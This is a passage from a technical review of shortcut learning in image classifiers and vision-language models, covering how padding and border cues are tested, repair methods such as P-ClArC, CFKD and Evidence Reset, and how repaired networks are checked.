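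The evidence that more training data helps is stronger than the evidence that cleaner data helps, which is mixed. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection of captioned pictures, averaged 78.7 percent on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, but these averages cover different model designs. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated, averaged only 49.7 percent.

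Dreyer and colleagues found that larger CLIP transformers were consistently better at separating real examples of a class from misleading pictures. A larger model may still do little better on the worst group, because it can improve on most misleading pictures and still fail on one combination. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, conclude from earlier studies that neither scale nor training without labels inherently solves the problem. The UrbanCars results support the claim about scale, but the cues in UrbanCars are natural context, so the results don't show whether a larger model would ignore a frame or a band of padding.

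Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether these models rely on such cues either. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which benchmarks 18 versions of CLIP, includes an example where one version correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. The same version mistook a jaguar for a cheetah even though it focused on the animal.

### Padding and text in models that answer questions

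Widely used vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions in words. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that such models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL, recognised objects less well when the things that usually appear with them were missing.

Padding affects these models too. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, placed pictures on larger white canvases and asked ten models the same 1,000 questions as before. Accuracy fell by at most 10 percent when they extended the canvas in both directions, and by 5 to 18 percent when they extended it in only one. The table gives the average share of originally correct answers that some of the models kept across canvas sizes, with the picture in the centre:

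| Model | Padding in one direction | Padding in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 52.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 86.6% |

Padding in one direction adds fewer white pixels but makes the picture unusually wide or tall. Schild and de Melo conclude that the shape disturbs how most of these models track position. LLaVA-1.5 is an exception in this table.

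The researchers also checked whether white itself was harmful by painting everything irrelevant to the question white. All the models improved, so white areas can't be very disruptive. But the painting also removes distractions, and that benefit could hide a small harmful effect. The researchers used only one colour and did not look for a link between the border and a particular answer.

*Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a border replacement test because it compares four fills: the mean colour, a constant, random values and a mirror image. It studies models that save time by discarding the image tokens that receive the least attention. Padding tokens received a lot of attention, so the models tended to keep them even though they contained no part of the original image. Accuracy on the benchmarks was similar for all four fills, but leaving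 out the padding tokens raised the average from 62.0 to 64.2 percent. The padding lowered accuracy by taking up places among the kept tokens, whatever its fill. We can't tell from the benchmark averages whether a blue border makes a model more likely to report an aeroplane.

Researchers have tested the effect of text in pictures more directly. *PragMatch* (2026) inserts misleading cues, including words, and finds that they can reverse a model's answer. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) pastes a label naming an absent object into each of 100 pictures and asks the model whether that object is there. The score is the share of "yes" answers with this label, minus the share with a similar label naming an object that is in the picture. Subtracting the second share keeps a model from scoring higher just because it says "yes" more often whenever a picture contains writing.

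### How a border test would have to change

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no tests of how current large vision-language models respond to border replacement, frames or coloured bars. The studies of padding and labels suggest how to design such tests.

A model's "yes" or "no" answer can replace the class score. The tester might add sky-blue bands to 200 street scenes and grey bands of the same size to copies of them, then ask the model whether each picture contains an aeroplane. If it answered "yes" for 14 of the blue versions and 2 of the grey ones, the blue would have raised the rate of false reports from 1 to 7 percent. The tester should also ask about a boat, in case blue bands make "yes" answers more common in general. Both versions need the same canvas, with the photograph in the same position, because Schild and de Melo found that shape and position can change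 the answer by themselves.

Counting answers misses changes too small to turn a "no" into a "yes". If the model provides the probabilities of its words, the tester can use

s = log p(yes) − log p(no)

as the score and compare it between fills, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the aeroplane score. For a model of the CLIP type, she can use the similarity between the picture and "a photo of an aeroplane", minus its similarity to a sentence about another object. The subtraction matters because an odd border may make the picture less similar to every sentence.

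A tester can also switch off tokens, as Jain and colleagues did, instead of repainting pixels. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) switched off the tokens covering the objects in VOC pictures. Classification accuracy fell from 73.4 to 31.4 percent for LLaVA 7B and from 97.1 to 52.9 percent for InternVL 8B. Switching off random tokens left accuracy at 73.0 and 97.3 percent, so the drop depended on which tokens were missing.

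A border version of this experiment would switch off the padding tokens and compare the result with switching off an equal number elsewhere in the background. The tester would have to remove the tokens before the encoder's first layer, because tokens exchange information inside the encoder. By the last layer, the tokens covering the aeroplane may already carry information about the blue band above it.

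## How is a confirmed shortcut removed, and how is the repair checked?

A developer who has confirmed that a classifier relies on image padding can change the training images or the classifier itself. Changing the images is usually simpler, because the developer's own program added the padding and can add different padding instead.

### Repairing the training pictures

Trimming the edge before training removes the cue from every picture, so the classifier can't learn to connect it with a label. This works if the whole cue lies inside the trimmed strip, as the dark frame on the leopard pictures did, but it also removes whatever else the strip contained. Padding is harder to trim because the network takes square images. Without the padding, an oblong photograph has to be cropped, which can cut off part of the aeroplane, or stretched, which makes a slim fuselage look fat.

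Another repair is to keep the bands but give them the same neutral colour in every picture. But the width and position of the bands can still act as a cue, and the network can still learn from the real sky inside the photograph. Mirror padding would be a poor choice, because it would reflect a clear sky into the bands and make them blue again.

The developer can also vary the fill at random during training. Suppose a training set has 100 pictures with aeroplanes and 900 without, and the program chooses among five fills, one of which is plain blue:

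| Padding | Aeroplane pictures with blue bands | Other pictures with blue bands | Share of blue-banded pictures that show an aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| copied edge pixels | 80 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 50% |
| random fill | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 10% |

Aeroplanes make up 10 percent of the whole set, so a blue band in the second row doesn't help predict the label. The program must choose the fill colour without using the label, and should choose again each time a picture comes up, because a single draw could by chance put one colour on too many aeroplanes. Random fills probably slow training, and they don't hide the width of the bands. Adding bands of random width to square photographs would weaken that cue.

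A watermark or frame that is already in the image file leaves fewer options. The simplest, according to Anders and colleagues, is to drop every affected picture, but this also discards any other useful information in those pictures. In the invented collection where 180 of the 200 aeroplane pictures had a white frame, this would leave 20 aeroplane pictures. The alternative is to add the artefact to pictures in other classes. Adding it is easier than removing it, because an opaque watermark has destroyed the pixels beneath it.

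For classification, Anders and colleagues suggest giving each class the same number of pictures with the artefact. That breaks the link between artefact and class if the classes are about equal in size, as in ImageNet. In the frame example, if the developer framed 180 of the 1,800 other pictures, half of all framed pictures would still show aeroplanes. The developer would have to frame 1,620 of the other pictures to match the 90 percent of aeroplane pictures that have frames.

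### Why a new fill at test time is not enough

Padding all future pictures with grey would stop blue bands from raising the aeroplane scores of buses, but it would leave the network's weights unchanged. The network would then miss the hazy aeroplane that scored 2 with a blue border and −1 without it, because training never made the network learn enough about wings to recognise the aeroplane without the border.

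Without retraining, photographs of empty sky could still get high aeroplane scores, and the original fault would return if somebody ran the old preparation program. Training with the new fill changes the model's rule, because relying on blue bands then causes errors that training is designed to reduce.

### Suppressing an artefact inside the network

Retraining a large network can be expensive, so Anders and colleagues developed a repair that needs little or no training. They had already found directions in a network's internal signals that stood for artefacts such as the grey border on mountain bike pictures. Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) inserts an extra step between two layers, which sets the signal along that direction to its average for pictures without the artefact:

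h(x) = x − v(v·x − v·z)

Here x is the list of signals for one picture, v is the artefact's direction as a vector of length 1, and z is the average of these lists over clean pictures. The dot product v·x measures how far x extends along v.

Suppose a layer has two signals, one for borders and one for wings, and the clean average is (1, 4). If v is (1, 0), the repair changes the signals of a bordered picture from (9, 5) to (1, 5). It also changes those of an unbordered picture from (1.2, 5) to (1, 5), so later layers receive the same input for both pictures.

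The repair depends on v representing only the artefact. If the estimated direction is (0.8, 0.6) instead, it partly represents wings. An unbordered picture with very clear wings and signals (1, 9) then becomes (−1.4, 7.2), losing some of its wing signal even though it had no border to suppress. The repair also applies to every class, so suppressing "plain blue at the top" might help with aeroplanes but remove something that a classifier legitimately uses for kites.

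Two related methods do require more training. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact's direction to the signals of pictures from all classes and then trains the later layers, so that the artefact no longer distinguishes the classes. The earlier layers stay fixed because otherwise the network could learn to represent the artefact along a new direction. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), a later method by some of the same researchers, adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty grows with the square of how much the score would change if the signals moved slightly along v.

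### Scaling down neurons that clean pictures don't use

All these repairs assume that the developer knows what the artefact is. In 2024, Lorenz Linhardt, Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon proposed a repair for developers who receive a finished network and don't know its faults. According to BIFOLD's *Pruning Clever-Hans strategies*, a summary from a Berlin research institute, the developer runs a set of clean pictures through the network and records how active each neuron is as the network classifies them. The developer then permanently scales each neuron by a factor between 0 and 1, with more active neurons getting factors closer to 1.

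For example, a neuron that responds to coloured plasters would be nearly inactive on skin photographs without plasters, so its output might be multiplied by 0.05. If a plaster in a later patient's photograph produced an output of 8, only 0.4 would reach the next layer. BIFOLD reports that the method significantly reduced errors of this kind on the ISIC 2019 skin photographs, but does not give the size of the reduction.

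The method can't distinguish a neuron that responds to an artefact from one that responds to something useful but rare. If the clean set contains no seaplanes, a neuron that detects floats will look as dispensable as one that detects plasters. BIFOLD says its researchers still want to reduce such collateral damage. Kauffmann and colleagues avoided some of this risk when they removed CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps, because they knew which cue they were looking for.

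Aeroplane pictures padded with copied edge pixels may look clean to a person, but they still activate the neurons that respond to blue bands. The clean set would therefore have to consist of square photographs or pictures with other fills, though real sky at the edge might still activate the same neurons.

### Training on generated counterexamples

Bender and colleagues repair a classifier with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which generates pictures that expose the classifier's mistakes. A program changes a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, either a person or another model, then judges whether the object itself has changed.

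Suppose the program makes the bands around a bus blue and the classifier switches to "aeroplane". The teacher sees that the picture still shows a bus, so the picture is added to the training set with the label "bus". If the program had drawn convincing wings and a tail, the teacher would have accepted the change. After repeating this for the other training pictures, the developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged set. The developer doesn't have to identify the cue in advance, because the generated pictures show what changes the classifier's answer.

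Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five two-class tasks. They measured average group accuracy, the mean accuracy across four groups, which are each class with and without the cue. In the first four tasks, the cue matched the label in 98 percent of the training pictures. A classifier that followed only the cue would get 98 percent of similar test pictures right, but its average group accuracy would be 50 percent because it would misclassify every picture in the two groups where the cue is misleading.

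| Task | Misleading cue | Before | After CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| smiling or not | opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| blond or not | gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| cancer in tissue or not | colour cast from the hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| stage of an ovarian follicle | size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

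To check whether the teacher's judgements mattered, the researchers also tried a teacher that accepted and rejected pictures at random, on an easier version of the squares task. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance with this teacher but improved with human and automatic ones, so the gain came from the teacher's judgements and not simply from having more pictures.

The picture generator matters just as much. With two older generators, the squares classifier stayed at 51.1 percent accuracy. One of these generators lowered accuracy on the tissue pictures from 55.3 to 48.4 percent. CFKD also improved linear classifiers built on UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue pictures, but by less. Their accuracy rose from 70.6 to 75.2 percent when UNI stayed fixed.

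Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods had the advantage of perfect labels showing which pictures contained the cue. CFKD also had an advantage, because in most of the experiments its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such data could train the final classifier on it directly. The results therefore show how CFKD performs with a very good teacher, and a tired specialist reviewing thousands of generated tissue pictures may do worse.

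### Which repairs held up in the 2026 comparison?

In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared five repairs on the same faulty networks: P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, CFKD and two methods that don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) gives extra weight during training to the groups on which the network does worst. Developers usually use Group DRO to train a network from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that were already faulty.

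The researchers deliberately chose hard conditions. They used the same five tasks, four of them in two versions, for a total of nine versions. Except for the follicle pictures, each version had 800 training pictures and 200 for validation, the set used to choose among repaired networks. The rarest groups had 8 pictures in training and 2 in validation. Every network was a small ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

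Averaging the nine published results for each method, with correct labels for the cue, gives these figures:

| Repair | Mean of the average group accuracies | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 64.7% | |
| DFR | 68.8% | 8 of 9 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 9 of 9 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 9 of 9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 8 of 9 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 8 of 9 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine tasks. On one version of the tissue task, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue pictures but couldn't tell what was wrong with them.

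When the labels came from SpRAy instead, they were usable for only five of the nine tasks. On those five, P-ClArC still improved every network. RR-ClArC was much less reliable, and its score on the follicle pictures fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, below the unrepaired network's 72.5 percent. CFKD doesn't use these labels, so it was unaffected.

Choosing among repaired networks was part of the trouble. When a group has only two validation pictures, one picture determines half of that group's accuracy and 12.5 percentage points of the average over four groups. A search through hundreds of settings can easily find one that gets both pictures right by luck. In one version of the blond task, applying P-ClArC after the first layer did best in validation, although applying it after the sixth gave the best results on the test set.

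The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on pictures that weren't used in the original training, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures to give every method the same data. For most tasks DFR had 32 pictures, and the network had already memorised nearly all of them, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicle task DFR had 372 pictures and came second, with 82.7 percent.

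This study doesn't independently confirm CFKD, because both researchers helped write the CFKD paper. Five of the nine CFKD scores are the same in both publications. On the follicle task, the final score is 83.9 percent in both, but the baseline is 65.9 percent in the CFKD paper and 72.5 percent in the later study, so the gain is 18.0 points in the first and 11.4 in the second. A test by another group, with human teachers, would be more convincing.

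### At what depth can a cue still be removed?

Delzer and Bender found no single layer of a network where repairs suited every task. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) studied why depth matters. They ran a network on two versions of a picture, one with a cue and one without. For each layer separately, they replaced the signals at the cue's location with those from the cue-free version, then ran the remaining layers.

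Their withdrawability score measures how much of the cue's effect each replacement undoes:

W = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

Suppose an aeroplane picture scores 8 with blue bands and 3 with grey ones. If replacing the bands' signals at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 3.5, W is 4.5/5, or 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7, W is 1/5, or 0.2. By the late layer, the network has mixed information about the bands into its signals for the rest of the picture, so replacing only the edge signals leaves most of the effect in place.

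Wang and Lu call the point after which W stays low "lock-in". They also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that remains at the cue's original location. Locality fell before withdrawability in 80 to 89 percent of cases. Stable lock-in occurred in 86 to 93 percent of cases, typically between 57 and 66 percent of the way through the network.

The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, refers to lock-in, which concerns removing a cue from one location partway through the network. Removing the cue from the picture itself undoes its whole effect by definition, because the formula uses the score without the cue as its reference. Lock-in therefore doesn't weaken the border replacement test, which changes the pixels before the first layer.

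Wang and Lu used these measurements to design a repair called Evidence Reset. For each picture, a small added network selects a layer where the cue has begun to spread but replacement still works. The researchers ranked the layers by multiplying (1 − locality) by W. A layer with a locality of 0.9 and a W of 0.95 scores about 0.1, one with 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.48, and one with 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.08, so the second ranks highest. A second added network fills in the cue's location from the surrounding signals, because no cue-free version of the picture exists when the classifier is in use.

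They tested it on UrbanCars, with its two misleading cues, and on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the misleading cue is a background of water or land. The table gives accuracy on the worst group and on pictures where the cues agree with the label, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

| Repair | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, cue agrees | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, cues agree |
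|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| cue edited out of the picture | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 95.8% | 68.9% | 94.9% |
| reset at the best single layer | 91.4% | 96.9% | 73.9% | 96.1% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

Editing out the cue raised accuracy on the worst groups but lowered it by five to eight points where the cue had agreed with the label. Padding with grey only at test time has the same tradeoff. Choosing a layer for each image raised accuracy on the worst groups by 2.4 and 3.4 points compared with using the best single layer for all images.

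Wang and Lu also report how much of the cue's influence remained after each repair. An unrepaired network should score exactly 1 by their definition, but they report 0.89 for Waterbirds and 0.92 for UrbanCars. This makes the figures hard to interpret, so worst-group accuracy is the safer evidence.

Evidence Reset also needs a mask showing where the cue is in every new picture. For padding, the program that prepares the images could produce a perfect mask. But it could also fill the padding differently, so retraining with random fills would be a simpler first repair.

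### Checking the repaired classifier

The first check is to repeat the border replacement test with the same pictures and fills. If the repair worked, noise borders should barely lower the aeroplane scores of aeroplane pictures, and sky-blue borders should barely raise those of other pictures.

A smaller change in score after a repair can be misleading, because the repair may shrink all the scores. Suppose aeroplane pictures originally averaged 6 and other pictures −4, and replacing the border with noise lowered the aeroplane scores by 3, or 30 percent of the 10-point gap between the groups. If the repaired network has a gap of only 5 points and the noise lowers the aeroplane scores by 1.5, the change is still 30 percent of the gap, and the network depends on the border as much as before.

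The test should also include fills not used in the repair. A network trained with five random fills may have learned to ignore those five but still react to a new one, such as a pale blue that fades into white.

Next, the tester measures accuracy on pictures where the cue is missing or misleading, such as aeroplanes parked in front of a terminal and buses under a clear sky. She should report each group separately and collect enough pictures for each, because small groups give imprecise estimates. If the true accuracy is 80 percent, the standard error is 4 points with 100 pictures but 28 points with two. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures may fall slightly, as it did in the Waterbirds column for pictures where the cue agrees with the label. This doesn't mean the repair failed, because some of the earlier right answers came from the cue.

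A repaired network can pass the border test and still have exchanged one shortcut for another. Here are three invented networks:

| Network | Change with noise, aeroplane pictures | Change with blue, other pictures | Parked aeroplanes recognised | Empty skies labelled "aeroplane" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the repair | −3.0 | +1.5 | 60% | 40% |
| now uses wings and tails | −0.3 | +0.1 | 85% | 3% |
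| now uses the sky inside the photograph | −0.3 | +0.1 | 50% | 70% |

The border results can't separate the two repaired networks, but the other columns can, provided the empty skies are square photographs.

Retraining can replace one shortcut with another. Once blue bands stop predicting the label, training strengthens the network's reliance on whatever else reduces the error, which may be wings or real sky. P-ClArC without further training can't teach the network a new shortcut, but it leaves any others in place. Wang and Lu take UrbanCars from a 2023 paper whose title says that shortcuts "come in multiples where mitigating one amplifies others".

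Delzer and Bender found possible second cues by accident. A few tissue pictures from one hospital had a black bar across part of the image, and by chance all of them showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the pictures by the bar instead of by the hospital's colour cast. In the blond task, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. The researchers had no labels for either cue, so they couldn't use group accuracies to check whether a repaired network relied on one of them.

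Checking several known cues by group takes a lot of data because each added cue doubles the number of groups. One cue and two classes make four groups, two cues make eight, and three make sixteen. If two cues are each misleading in 2 percent of the pictures, independently of each other, both are misleading in only 4 pictures in 10,000. A tester can make the missing combinations herself, for example by putting grey bands around a parked aeroplane and blue ones around a bus.

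To find cues that nobody has thought of, she can run SpRAy on the repaired network and look for new clusters. She can also generate minimal image changes that alter the network's answers, as Bender and colleagues did after their repair. Before the repair, these changes switched the answer from "serious" to "smiling" by altering the copyright tag, and from "non-blond" to "blond" by altering the person's makeup. Afterwards, they altered the facial expression and the hair.
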